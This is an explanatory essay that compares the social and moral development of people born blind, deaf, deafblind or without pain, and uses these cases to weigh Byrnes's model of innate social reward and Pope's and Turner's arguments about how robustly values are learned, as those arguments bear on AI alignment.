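If the basic way people process emotion depended on sight or hearing, people born blind and people born deaf should process the same emotional events quite differently. Giada Lettieri, Luca Cecchetti and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study, *Dissecting abstract, modality-specific and experience-dependent coding of affect in the human brain*, by scanning people's brains during the film *101 Dalmatians*. Participants born blind listened to the film, and participants born deaf watched it without sound. People who could see and hear got the sound, the pictures or both.

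The researchers compared brain activity with moment-to-moment ratings of the emotions the film aroused. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex carried information about the kind of emotion, regardless of which senses people used or had grown up with. Activity in part of the temporal lobe similarly reflected how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. Elsewhere in the brain, responses depended more on which senses people had grown up with than on whether they were watching or listening.

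The result suggests that the brain can develop a shared way of representing emotions without sight or without hearing. But each group still had the other sense, and the scans cannot show whether participants felt sorry for a frightened puppy or only recognised that the scene was frightening.

### Deafblind children on film

Children born both deaf and blind receive social signals mainly through touch, smell and movement. In the 1960s and 1970s the Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed several such children. They smiled and laughed when they played, cried when they were unhappy, and frowned and stamped when they were angry. They hugged people they knew and pushed away strangers, whom they could tell by smell, although no stranger had ever hurt them.

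The children could not have learned these expressions by watching or listening. They might have learned them by feeling other people's faces, but Eibl-Eibesfeldt saw the same expressions in a deafblind child born without usable arms. He also filmed children with such severe brain damage that carers could not teach them to use a spoon, and thought it unlikely that they had learned something as complicated as a smile.

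The films are good evidence that basic expressions and a wish for contact can develop without sight or hearing. But a child who hugs someone may be asking for comfort, so a hug does not show that the child cares how the other person feels. Testing for such concern is especially hard because infections that can leave a baby deafblind, such as rubella, often damage the brain as well. If a deafblind child shows little concern for others, the cause might be a lack of language, a brain injury or both.

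### Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller

The two most famous deafblind people, Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller, left much fuller records, but neither was born deafblind. Bridgman lost her sight and hearing, along with most of her smell and taste, to scarlet fever at two, and Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. Both had already spent more than a year seeing faces, hearing voices and learning their first words. Their lives can show how concern for others developed afterwards, when most communication came through touch, but not whether it could have started without those early experiences.

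Bridgman entered a school for the blind in Boston in 1837, aged seven. Its director, Samuel Gridley Howe, taught her words with raised letters and later by spelling into her hand. Charles Dickens visited her in 1842 and reprinted Howe's reports in *American Notes*. One report describes her mother's first visit to the school, about six months after Bridgman left home. Bridgman felt her mother's hands and dress, did not recognise her and turned away. When she realised who it was, she clung to her mother and ignored her playmates.

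Howe believed that moral feelings are inborn and hoped that Bridgman would prove it, so we should read his praise of her conscience with some caution. His less flattering observations are more convincing. She looked down on classmates she thought less intelligent and made them wait on her, and she became jealous when other children got too much attention. She was affectionate, but also as concerned with status as many children who can see and hear.

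Charles Darwin cited Bridgman in his 1872 book on emotional expression. She laughed, clapped and blushed when someone spelled out a letter from a friend, and Darwin argued that she could not have learned this by imitation. But she had seen people laugh during her first two years, so the children Eibl-Eibesfeldt studied are better evidence on whether such expressions are learned by imitation.

Keller was six when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in 1887. Until then she had used simple signs of her own, such as a push for "go". In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she recalls smashing a new doll in a temper and feeling no sorrow. Later that day, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller understood that things have names. Back indoors, she tried to put the doll together again and, she writes, felt repentance for the first time.

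Earlier in the same book, Keller says that she used to kick her nurse, knew that it hurt, and felt something like regret once her temper had passed. She could not remember this feeling ever stopping her from doing it again. If her memory is right, she had some concern for others before Sullivan came, so her conscience did not come entirely from the language Sullivan taught her. Words may have helped her think about what she had done and act differently.

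Keller was 22 when the book came out and had spent years discussing her childhood with Sullivan, so the contrast between life before and after the pump may have grown with retelling. Besides language, Sullivan gave her constant company and firm discipline, either of which could have taught her to control her temper.

Keller's early months of hearing may have helped her too. *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* reports that a severe delay in learning a first language can permanently impair complex grammar, yet Keller went on to write a dozen books. A child deafblind from birth who first encounters language at six might find it much harder to learn than she did, so we cannot infer from Keller's success how such a child's conscience would develop.

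## The cases compared, and a model of innate social reward tested on them

The first table below shows what each condition takes away, and the second shows the outcomes for people who have it. "Not measured" marks outcomes that no published study appears to have measured.

| Condition from birth | Channel lost | Social rewards probably lost | Social rewards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Sight | Seeing faces, smiles and eye contact | Voices, touch, warmth, smell |
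| Insensitivity to pain | Pain, and in the SCN9A form smell | Relief when someone soothes a pain, perhaps some pleasure in slow stroking | Faces, voices, being held, other people's attention |
| NTRK1 form of insensitivity to pain | Pain, temperature and much of the body's internal state | Relief from pain, bodily warmth, probably the pleasure of a caress | Faces, voices, the pressure of being held |
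| Fewer C-tactile fibres (the Swedish family) | Part of gentle touch, some pain | Some of the pleasure of a caress | Nearly everything else |
| Möbius syndrome | Facial movement | Smiles won by smiling first | Faces, voices, touch, smell |
| Deafness | Hearing, and often early language | Soothing voices, laughter, spoken praise | Faces, touch, warmth, smell |
| Deafblindness | Sight and hearing | Faces and voices | Touch, warmth, smell |

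| Condition from birth | Recognising feelings | Reasoning about minds | Caring about others | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Mixed results with voices | Modest delay, then mostly catch up | Stories of misfortune affect them as much as sighted people; helping not measured | Slower overall in one study, but level on fairness |
| Insensitivity to pain | Good with faces and words, but underestimate injuries seen on their own | Not measured | Usual scores on an empathy questionnaire; helping not measured | Not measured |
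| NTRK1 form of insensitivity to pain | Not measured | Not measured | Clinical reports only, confused by intellectual disability | Not measured |
| Fewer C-tactile fibres (the Swedish family) | Judge others' pleasure in touch by their own | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Möbius syndrome | Most adults read clear expressions well and faint ones less well | Not measured | Slight differences in bodily response, if any; helping not measured | Not measured |
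| Deafness | Older children rate themselves lower | Long delay with late language, little or none with sign from birth | Usual affective empathy according to parents, somewhat less helping | Late signers match native signers with pictures, but not with signed stories |
| Deafblindness | Not measured | Not measured | Films show affection; concern not measured | Not measured |

The columns on reasoning about minds and on moral judgement have entries only for blindness and deafness. Many studies support the entries on reasoning about minds, but each entry on moral judgement comes from a single study. Most entries in the column on caring are indirect evidence, because they come from questionnaires or from ratings of how a story feels. Deafness is the only case in which researchers have watched whether people help someone who is upset.

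The available results form a rough pattern. People who lack sight or hearing tend to develop reasoning about beliefs late, especially if they also lack early language. People who lack signals from their own body misjudge the feeling they are missing, such as the pain of an injury or the pleasure of a caress. There is no good evidence that people with any of these conditions, as a group, understand others but do not care about them.

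### Channels that back one another up

Blind and deaf children have nearly opposite losses, yet neither group seems to grow up indifferent to others. The simplest explanation is that the senses can substitute for one another. A baby can learn that its mother is near, and that this is good, from her face, voice, smell or touch.

Sighted babies of blind parents offer a small test of this idea, because their main caregiver makes little eye contact with them. The babies in the Birkbeck study looked less at adults' eyes, but their overall social communication was typical, according to Medical Xpress (2015). Atsushi Senju, who led the study, thinks infants learn from their parents how best to interact with them. The study suggests that children can get less of a social signal such as eye contact without much harm, but it doesn't show that they can do without it entirely.

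Other senses also vary in how well they can make up for a missing one. A baby can tell that its mother is there as well from her voice as from her face. But Domenici and colleagues note that people rely mainly on visual cues to tell emotional expressions apart, so hearing a voice does not fully replace seeing a face. Some senses have hardly any substitute, as with pain, since no other sense conveys what a burn feels like.

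### Byrnes's model

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain to advance AI safety, has proposed a model in which this kind of back-up follows from the brain's wiring. He described it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and extended it in two essays from November 2025, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*.

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, mainly the cortex, builds all our concepts from experience. The steering part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies, including the reward circuitry. When you hear that your friend Zoe has lost her job, that thought is a pattern of activity in your cortex, and its meaning depends on everything you have learned about Zoe and about jobs. The genome cannot have wired that pattern to sympathy in advance, a limit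 that the alignment researcher Alex Turner has also stressed. Byrnes therefore has to explain how the steering part detects that a friend is unhappy.

Byrnes's answer has four steps.

1. **Noticing a person.** The brainstem has crude innate detectors for the sight, sound, touch and smell of another human being. Whichever detector fires, it switches on the same signal, which Byrnes calls the "social attention reflex" in the 2026 revision. A learning circuit picks up what usually goes with this signal, so that eventually the mere thought of Zoe can switch it on.
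2. **Learning one's own feelings.** Other circuits, called short-term predictors, learn which patterns in the cortex go with the person's own feelings. One learns to predict displeasure, another pain, another excitement. They learn only while the person is attending to his or her own body.
3. **Reading someone else's feelings.** When the social signal comes on, attention leaves one's own body for a fraction of a second. The concepts for feelings then settle on whatever fits the other person. If Zoe looks miserable, the concept of misery becomes active, and the displeasure predictor responds to it as it would to one's own misery. Because the social signal is on, the steering part treats this response as news about Zoe.
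4. **Turning the reading into reward.** The steering part makes Zoe's displeasure feel bad if it has her down as a friend, and good if it has her down as an enemy. The more that seems to be at stake in dealing with her, the stronger the effect.

Byrnes gave a simpler example of the third step in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). A predictor that has learned to make you cringe when someone punches you in the stomach will fire weakly when you see a man get punched, because the two thoughts overlap. The response is fast and involuntary, and can just as well lead to gloating or envy as to kindness.

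This resembles embodied simulation but requires less. The observer must reuse a concept learned from his or her own feelings, but need not copy a facial expression or re-create a sensation in the body. The predictors must also stop learning while they respond to someone else. Otherwise they would soon learn that Zoe's misery is not accompanied by misery in the observer, and would stop responding to it.

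Byrnes regards the innate detectors and the predictors as solid, and he feels "pretty good" about the step of reading other people's feelings. But he calls the specific social instincts he builds from these parts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### The reward as a product

Byrnes presents the model in circuit diagrams, but its core amounts roughly to a product:

reward = G × S × F × P

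G is 1 when the social signal is on and 0 when it is off. S is how much seems to be at stake, which Byrnes identifies with a brief jump in bodily arousal. F ranges from negative for an enemy to positive for a friend. P is how the other person seems to feel, from negative for displeasure to positive for pleasure.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a friend cuts her hand and cries. You notice her (G = 1), a good deal seems to be at stake (S = 1.5), she is a friend (F = 0.5) and she seems very unhappy (P = −0.8). The reward is 1 × 1.5 × 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.6, so her injury is bad for you too. If you bandage her hand and P rises to −0.2, the reward rises to −0.15, which gives you a reason to help. If she were an enemy (F = −0.5), the reward from the same cut would be +0.6.

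*Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail, each of which changes one term in the product. Ignoring someone, or not seeing them as a person at all, sets G to 0. Regarding them as an enemy reverses F, and regarding them as unimportant shrinks S. Wrongly believing that they are fine changes P.

Looking away from the injured friend would give a reward of 0, which is better than the −0.15 from helping. Byrnes accepts this and thinks it explains why carers burn out. For him the puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety keeps pulling their attention back, that love and a general interest in people play a part, and that they enjoy the thought of others admiring their compassion.

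That last motive comes from the same circuit. When Zoe looks you in the eye, she is usually thinking about you, so her pleasure or displeasure tends to be about you. According to *Social drives 2*, a child who is often rewarded in such moments comes to want approval from friends and from people he or she admires, and so to follow their norms. Byrnes calls this reward "Approval Reward", as opposed to the "Sympathy Reward" that comes from other people's feelings in general. He thinks these two rewards are most of the reason moral principles seem appealing.

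The product simplifies even Byrnes's own view. He thinks, for example, that very high arousal can be unpleasant whatever the other person feels.

### Predictions for blindness and deafness

Byrnes has not worked out what his model implies for the conditions in the tables, apart from a brief remark about blind people. The predictions below are this report's own.

In someone born blind, the detectors for faces and ways of walking never fire, but a voice, a touch or a smell can still set G to 1. The person's own feelings are intact, so the predictors train normally. The model therefore predicts ordinary caring. It predicts the same for deaf people, who can see faces, and even for deafblind people, who have touch and smell. The limited evidence agrees with these predictions. Stories of misfortune upset blind adults as much as sighted ones, and the deafblind children whom Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed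 hugged people they knew.

The agreement only weakly supports the model, because almost any result would have been compatible with it. The model does not specify how often the signal has to come on during childhood, so if blind people had turned out to be less caring, one could have said that their signal came on too rarely. Any theory that allows several routes to the same outcome would also predict ordinary caring.

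When a reader suggested that people have innate reactions to particular facial expressions, Byrnes replied that "blind people seem to have normal social intuitions", so such reactions are probably not the main explanation of social instincts. But this evidence is compatible with both the reader's theory and Byrnes's own if one cue can substitute for another. A child might have innate reactions to both smiles and laughter, and manage well with laughter alone.

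The word "normal" also leaves out the autism-like traits of many blind children. The Astral Codex Ten post *Blindness, Schizophrenia, and Autism* points out that even those who do not seem autistic have unusually many such traits. It speculates that blindness shifts some general setting in how the brain learns, which would have little to do with social reward. Byrnes attributes the social side of autism to an oversensitive arousal system. In his account, many autistic people avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them, and so develop a weak drive for approval. Eye contact cannot overwhelm children born blind, though a sudden voice or touch might. A lack of shared attention seems a better explanation of their traits, since many of them later lose these traits while remaining blind.

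More specifically, the model predicts that being slow to understand false beliefs does not by itself make a child slow to care. According to Byrnes, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people feel, not to what they see or think. The steering part has no concept of a saxophone, for example, so it cannot use the information that Zoe is looking at one. The prediction fits the Nicaraguan homesigners, who failed every false-belief task but readily engaged with other people, and the deaf children whose parents reported ordinary affective empathy.

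Helping is a less clear case. Knowing how someone feels often requires knowing what they believe, so a child who is wrong about their beliefs will also get P wrong. The model is therefore consistent with the slightly lower rate of helping among deaf children, but it would also be consistent with an ordinary rate.

The model also makes no firm prediction about approval. Byrnes thinks that people whose social signal mostly comes on when others are attending to them will want approval more than they feel compassion. A blind child misses eye contact, which should weaken the wish for approval, but also misses the sight of people across the room who are busy with something else, which should weaken compassion. Blindness could weaken either one more, and nobody seems to have measured which.

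Shame, guilt and pride were all weaker in children with cochlear implants. A single approval circuit behind all three emotions would explain this, but so would hearing less praise and scolding, even without such a circuit.

### Predictions for missing pain, touch and body signals

Byrnes counts pain, temperature and gentle touch as inner senses because they give information about the state of an organ, the skin. Conditions that affect these senses therefore interfere with the training of the model's predictors, which makes them a better test of the model than blindness.

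A pain predictor learns from felt pain, so in someone who has never felt any, it produces no output when another person gets hurt. The predictor for general displeasure still gets plenty of training from grief, fear and frustration. Such a person should therefore respond to an injured friend who is visibly upset, but much less to an injury without visible distress. In the invented example, P might be −0.7 when the friend cries and only −0.1 when her face is hidden.

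Danziger's patients behaved much like this. They underestimated pain in the accident clips, where they could not see the victim's face or hear a cry. The model does better here than with blindness because it specifies which situations should be difficult. But Danziger published these results long before Byrnes proposed the model, and ignorance of how much such accidents hurt would also explain them.

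In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that we assume by default that others feel what we would feel in their place, and correct the assumption only when we notice that it is wrong. Paul, who loved being in hospital with two broken legs, would often have needed to correct it. People who pay close attention to others should notice more of these mistakes. That would explain why the patients with higher empathy scores attributed more pain to accident victims, though this link rests on only 12 people.

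The patients' ordinary brain responses to other people's pain do not help to test the model, because it allows so many locations for the predictors of one's own feelings that hardly any scan could count against it. In 2024 Byrnes guessed that these predictors were in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. In the 2026 revision, Byrnes added the insula, the precuneus and part of the nucleus accumbens as possibilities, then wrote "I really don't know".

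In the model, gentle touch is an inner sense, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) also lists soft touch among the innate signs that another person is present. If the model is right, the Swedish carriers should misjudge how much others enjoy a caress, because their own predictor learned from an unusual sensation. But they should care about people as much as anyone else does, because faces and voices still switch on the social signal. In the brushing experiment they did misjudge others' enjoyment, though they may simply have asked themselves what they would like. Nobody has tested whether they care about people as much as others do.

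The model makes no definite prediction about the NTRK1 form of pain insensitivity, though this could be the most revealing case. If the feelings that train the predictors arise mostly inside the brain, losing nerves from the body should matter little beyond pain, temperature and touch. If those feelings depend on signals from the body, people with this condition should have trouble reading almost any feeling in others. To find out which is true, researchers would need to ask patients with normal intellect about fear, joy and embarrassment as well as pain.

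### Predictions for Möbius syndrome

Facial paralysis removes no input to the circuit. A child with Möbius syndrome can see, hear and touch other people, and has a full set of feelings to train the predictors. The model therefore predicts that these children will care about others as other children do, but nobody has measured this properly.

The model is less definite about recognising expressions. In replies to comments on his post, Byrnes says we might learn that a smile means pleasure by noticing ourselves smile when we feel pleased, or we might learn it in some other way. A child who cannot smile would have to learn it in other ways, such as noticing that people smile when they open presents. That might take longer and work less well for faint smiles, which would explain the slight deficit that Japee and colleagues found. But if the other ways work well enough, there should be no deficit,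 as in the two people who passed all five of Vannuscorps's tasks. The model allows both results, so neither supports it.

### Empathy without a special circuit

All these results might have a simpler explanation. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that a brain can come to share others' feelings simply by learning what is good or bad for itself. It cannot try every situation, so it generalises from those it has experienced. It also uses many of the same concepts for itself and for others, because two separate sets would take twice the space and learning. The thought "she is in pain" therefore resembles "I am in pain", and the brain treats it as somewhat bad too. On this account, evolution may have strengthened or restrained empathy, but did not need to build a circuit for it.

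Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that such spillover would not last. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but will find out with the first bite. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But no pleasant touch follows, so the baby's brain should learn that other people's hugs bring it nothing. Byrnes accepts that the two thoughts really do overlap, and continue to, and his own model depends on this, but he denies that overlap alone can keep motivating anyone.

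One commenter suggested that a young child's well-being depends so heavily on other people's that the spillover might remain useful. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once they stop being useful. As a small child he had some selfish interest in his parents' happiness, but that interest ended when he could support himself. This is a strong objection to the simplest form of Millidge's account. It is weaker if some further mechanism keeps the spillover from being unlearned, but that version of the account starts to resemble Byrnes's.

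The two accounts agree about most of the conditions. Under both, blind and deaf people can care about others, because they can find out how others feel through their remaining senses. Both also predict that someone who has never felt pain will be less moved by an injury than by a cry.

They differ more clearly on similarity. Millidge predicts that people empathize more with those who resemble them, because their thoughts about themselves and the other person overlap more. In Landmann and colleagues' experiment, however, visually impaired listeners were no more affected by misfortunes when the narrator was visually impaired too. This is only slight evidence against Millidge's prediction, because losing a friend is much the same whether or not one can see, so the shared impairment may have added little to the overlap.

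Studying a person with no innate means of detecting other people would better test the two accounts against each other. Byrnes's model implies that such a person would never come to care about others, however much they learned about others' feelings, while Millidge's implies that this knowledge could be enough. No known condition comes close, since even deafblind people can feel and smell those around them.

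Psychological experiments may not settle the question either. A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed several, including one on whether stage fright grows with the number of faces looking at the speaker. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. If frightened speakers looked at the audience more, the looking might cause the fright, and if they looked less, they might be looking away to avoid the fright. He added that he was "acutely aware of the risk of post-hoc storytelling".

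He has more hope for tracing the circuit. Researchers would first find a detector for faces, or its equivalent in an animal, and then follow its connections to the cells that produce the social signal. If those cells exist and sensory channels back one another up, the cells should also respond to another animal's smell or call, even in an animal that grew up in the dark.

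## The argument that blind people's values show value learning is robust

Pope made his argument about blindness in 2022, in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers. He and Turner were developing "shard theory", an account of how people come to have values. In this theory, a value is a set of shards, which are influences on a person's decisions that past rewards have built up and that become active in particular situations.

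CHAI's summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The sight triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then become more likely around friends in future. People born blind never get this reward, so the theory needs others, such as the sound of a laugh, to explain how they come to value their friends.

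### Evolution or childhood?

The discussion was about how to predict what an AI system will end up valuing. Many alignment researchers take evolution as a warning that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring, yet people use contraception.

Pope thinks this is the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped people's reward circuitry and way of learning, which produced each person's values during their lifetime. He thinks training an AI is more like a childhood than like the history of a species. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) adds that an animal learns a vast amount during its life, but all of it is lost when its generation dies. Evolution keeps only a slight change in how common various traits are.

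Pope put rough weights on the evidence about how a learner's values relate to what its training rewards. He gave about 66% to human learning, 4% to evolution, and the other 30% to sources such as economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and machine learning experiments. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply, and chose them mainly because he thought AI training resembles human learning. He also argued that people provide far more evidence than evolution, because there are billions of them, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing, while the human species evolved only once. He conceded that all these people represent only a small part of the range of possible learning processes.

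One commenter objected that reward circuitry and brain structure hardly vary between people. If so, billions of human lives are mostly repeats of one experiment, and are little evidence of what would happen with different circuitry. Pope had pointed out that a person who grows up loving dogs would probably not want a future without them, however powerful they became. The commenter replied that this works only because human reward circuitry has compassion built in, and that someone designing an AI would first have to find circuitry that does the same job, through a search much like evolution.

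### Pope's argument

Pope answered with the case of people born blind, whose rewards differ a good deal from other people's. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People born blind never receive the innate rewards that depend on sight.
2. The part of their cortex that would have handled vision does other work instead.
3. Blindness was such a severe handicap for our ancestors that evolution probably could not have prepared a repair for the way blind people form values.
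4. Blind people end up with human values anyway.
5. So the formation of human values cannot be very sensitive to the exact settings of the reward circuitry or the learning process.

The point about evolution is meant to answer the easy objection that blind people inherited a special back-up program for forming values. If they had, their success would show only that the program works.

Pope hopes to apply this conclusion to AI alignment. In 2023 he said on the podcast AXRP that the best way to align an AI would be to have it form values through the same underlying process as people, as far as possible. He compared this to copying a painting with real paint instead of a camera. The camera captures the colours more exactly, but a painter will also reproduce things nobody thought to ask for, such as the texture or the smell. Similarly, imitating the process that produces human values might capture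 parts of them that nobody has managed to describe. But any imitation will differ from the original process in many details, so the plan depends on those details not mattering much.

### Are the lost rewards the important ones?

A totally blind child gets no reward from seeing anything, but nobody has a list of the innate visual rewards, and many of them may have nothing to do with other people. A baby may enjoy bright colours or moving lights, for example, and losing that pleasure would hardly affect whether the child grows up kind. The argument holds only if the lost rewards include some that normally help children come to care about others. The most likely candidates are seeing faces and smiles and making eye contact.

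Voices and touch seem to give blind babies much of the reward that sighted babies get from seeing smiles, though perhaps less dependably. Fraiberg's blind babies became attached to their parents but smiled less regularly than sighted babies. No study has compared how rewarding infants find a voice, a hug and a smile, so it is unclear what share of the total reward a blind baby loses.

At least three explanations could account for why blind people still care about others. Visual rewards may matter little for learning to care. They may matter, but voices and touch can replace them. Or people may be able to learn to care without any innate social rewards. Only the last explanation would make value formation as robust as Pope suggests, and the fact that blind people care about others is no reason to prefer it to the other two.

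A missing reward also differs from a wrong one. When the cause of blindness lies in the eye, the reward circuitry may be ordinary. It gets no input from the eyes, but it never rewards the child for anything unusual. Blindness therefore can't show how well value formation would survive a fault that made other people's distress enjoyable.

### Is the rewired cortex a serious disturbance?

Pope is right that the visual cortex of blind people takes on other functions. The science writer Susanne Bard describes a study in which Rita Loiotile and colleagues played stories to blind and sighted people. Activity in the visual cortex rose and fell at the same times in the listeners who had been born blind, but not in the sighted ones, which suggests that the region was processing the stories.

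This greatly changes how the brain divides up its work, but it may not disturb the learning process much. Pope himself told AXRP that the genome gives the cortex a starting structure containing little information about behaviour. If the cortex is a general learner of this kind, we would expect the unused part to take on whatever input reaches it. The same learning process then works on different material, as it does when a child grows up in a different country.

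The rewiring also spares the circuits that compute innate rewards, which seem to be the most relevant parts of the brain. These circuits lie mostly deep in the brain, well away from the visual cortex. The rewiring is therefore decent evidence that values do not depend on a fixed division of labour in the cortex, but poor evidence about the reward circuitry, which Pope's critic had asked about.

### Could evolution have prepared a back-up?

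Evolution probably did not produce any adaptation specifically for blind children. Few people were born blind, and those who were must have had fewer surviving children on average, so such an adaptation had little opportunity to spread.

But a back-up could help blind people even if it evolved for other reasons. Every baby spends time in the dark, sleeps against a parent it can't see, or rides on someone's back, and newborns see poorly. A baby that could find comfort only in a visible face would be badly off every night, so selection could easily have favoured several ways of finding comfort, which would also help a child born blind.

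The most damaging possibility for the argument is that blind people's values are robust because human reward circuitry is redundant, not because learning values is easy in general. Pope's premise rules out a mechanism specifically for compensating for blindness, but it doesn't rule out general redundancy.

### How sure is it that blind people's values are ordinary?

Everyday life gives good evidence that blind and sighted people's values don't differ greatly, and the few experiments support this, but nobody has measured whether blind people help others as much as sighted people do. Small differences would be consistent with Pope's conclusion, since he claims only that value formation is not very sensitive.

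A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values* raised a deeper worry about similar values. If we could rerun human evolution and learning under similar conditions, we might get people who behave much like us but whose values would lead to a world we would hate if someone very powerful pursued them to the limit. One of Pope's allies replied that Pope wanted to understand the mechanism by which people form values, not to rerun evolution and hope for the best.

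That reply clarifies what Pope was proposing, but it does not remove the worry. Blind and sighted people have only been compared in ordinary situations, where rather different values can lead to the same behaviour. There is no particular reason to suspect that their values would differ under extreme conditions, but all the evidence that they match comes from ordinary ones.

The values may also have a source other than innate reward. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what is known about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning. If a mother explains to her blind daughter that a remark hurt her brother, the girl can use what she knows about him to understand why it mattered, without having seen his expression. If children learn much of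 their concern for others this way, losing visual rewards may have little effect because families and language make up for them.

### Turner's argument about location

Turner used blindness for a different purpose in a 2022 post about what the genome can build into a brain. He began by supposing that we want to train an AI that values trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training we can't know where in the network that concept will be or how the network will encode it. So we can't write a program in advance that looks up the concept and rewards the AI for thinking about it.

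Turner thinks the genome is in the same position. A child learns the concept of a person, of death or of being cheated, and the genome cannot specify in advance which brain cells will carry it. It can specify circuits that respond to raw sensory signals, because the nerves from the eye always arrive in the same place. Turner was willing to accept, for example, an innate detector for cute faces connected to those nerves. But he concluded that the genome could not specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family and rewards the thought.

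Someone might reply that concepts do form in predictable places. Brain areas that detect edges develop first, areas for shapes form near them, and the concept of a person might always end up in roughly the same position relative to both. An innate circuit could then check that spot.

Turner argued that the brains of people born blind are laid out very differently, so their concept of a person should be in a different place. A circuit that read from the usual place would pick up the wrong thing, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces. Since they do care about others, either the circuit is not an important cause of caring or, as Turner thought, it does not exist.

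He first put the chance that evolution had found some other way for the genome to detect such thoughts at under 4%. After talking to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he raised it to about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s debate about instinct. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had considered pecking innate in chicks, but other research traced it to movements the chick had developed inside the egg.

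### Does the concept of a person move?

Turner's argument is weakest in assuming that the concept of a person ends up somewhere else in a blind brain. When Bedny and colleagues scanned adults born blind, stories about people's beliefs activated the same regions as in sighted adults. Thinking about beliefs is not the same as having a concept of a person, but these are the regions where one would first look for such a concept. The big changes are in the visual cortex, and even those follow a pattern that blind people share, since activity there was synchronized across Loiotile's listeners.

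A circuit that checked a whole region for activity might therefore work about as well in a blind person as in a sighted one. Another commenter similarly argued that a change in the brain's physical layout reveals little about whether it runs a different algorithm. Turner had called the evidence from blindness decisive, which looks too strong.

His broader claim has better support from reasoning that does not depend on evidence about blind people. Byrnes distinguished between brain regions and individual cells. Most people may well store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even the same millimetre, but it is very unlikely that the same cells store it in everyone, especially since cultures have different ideas of death and young children have none. A region that deals with people in general also responds to enemies, strangers and characters in stories, so activity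 there would be a crude signal for rewarding kindness.

### Ways around the problem

Several commenters suggested that the genome could target learned concepts without encoding where in the brain they form. One proposed that it might encode the locations of simple concepts, such as "something hot is touching my elbow", and use other concepts' distances from these to locate them. Turner replied that his point about blindness had already dealt with this, but that reply depends on his assumption about the blind brain's layout.

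Another suggestion was that a crude innate detector trains a more accurate learned one. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays nearby, which is nearly always its mother, so it learns to recognise and follow her. If the chick first sees a person or even a glider, it may follow that instead. Pope agreed that the genome can influence learning in this way. Turner pointed out that the detector responds to sensory input and does not depend on locating a learned concept.

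So the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. The genome may not be able to specify a detector for the thought "my friend is sad", but it can specify a response to sobbing, and the learned part of the brain can connect the sobbing to the friend. Byrnes's model is an elaborate proposal of this kind. Such proposals fit the evidence from blind people well, provided that some of the crude innate detectors respond to sound or touch.

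A third critic thought the link runs through the body. In this account, thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off old circuits for fear and fighting, which change the state of the body, and the newer parts of the brain learn to predict those changes. The genome can then reach the learned idea of danger through the bodily response. Turner asked whether anyone knows this. People with the NTRK1 form of pain insensitivity, who lack many of the nerves that carry such signals, would be a better test of the idea than blind people.

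### Small changes and large ones

Pope also answered the critic's point about dogs. He wrote that someone whose reward for playing with dogs was slightly stronger would like dogs a bit more, but would not want to fill the universe with tiny dog faces. He added that reward circuitry cannot contain compassion as such and can only reward actions that compassion probably caused. Since this clumsy method works in people, he argued, the problem "can't be that hard".

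The claim about small changes is plausible, and research on heredity offers a rough check on it. In a later exchange with an evolutionary psychologist who thought shard theory understated the role of genes, Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in people's traits, including their values. He had also written that most genetic influences on values work through differences in reward circuitry or the environments that go with certain genes. Together, these views imply that reward circuitry varies enough between people to affect what they value.

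This partly answers the objection that everyone has the same circuitry, but it also makes value formation look more sensitive. Heritable differences in values can still be compatible with robust value learning, because heritability is the share of existing differences between people that genes explain. If people's values mostly fall within a narrow range, genes could explain half of the differences without anyone ending up far outside it. That would fit Pope's view that small causes have small effects. But none of this is evidence about circuitry outside the normal human range.

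The claim that the problem can't be hard is less convincing. An indirect method can still need a lot of careful setup. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, though that is far fewer than the millions or billions needed to describe everything an adult likes. Blindness leaves some of this circuitry without input, but the rest works as usual, and any part of it might be essential.

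Another commenter argued that in human learning, values often don't match rewards. For instance, someone who grows up among trustworthy people may be easy to exploit in a harsher place. Pope accepted this and said he had claimed only that the relationship between rewards and values is predictable. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed everyone else, because pressing it would violate values they already have.

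### Psychopathy

Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, contrasts with blindness. People with psychopathy usually have all their senses and can often work out what others think and want, an ability some of them use to manipulate people. They had, or at least could have had, the same exposure to faces, voices and touch as other children, yet they care much less about others. One of the people who agreed with Pope about human learning mentioned psychopathy in passing as an example of how different reward circuitry might lead to very different values.

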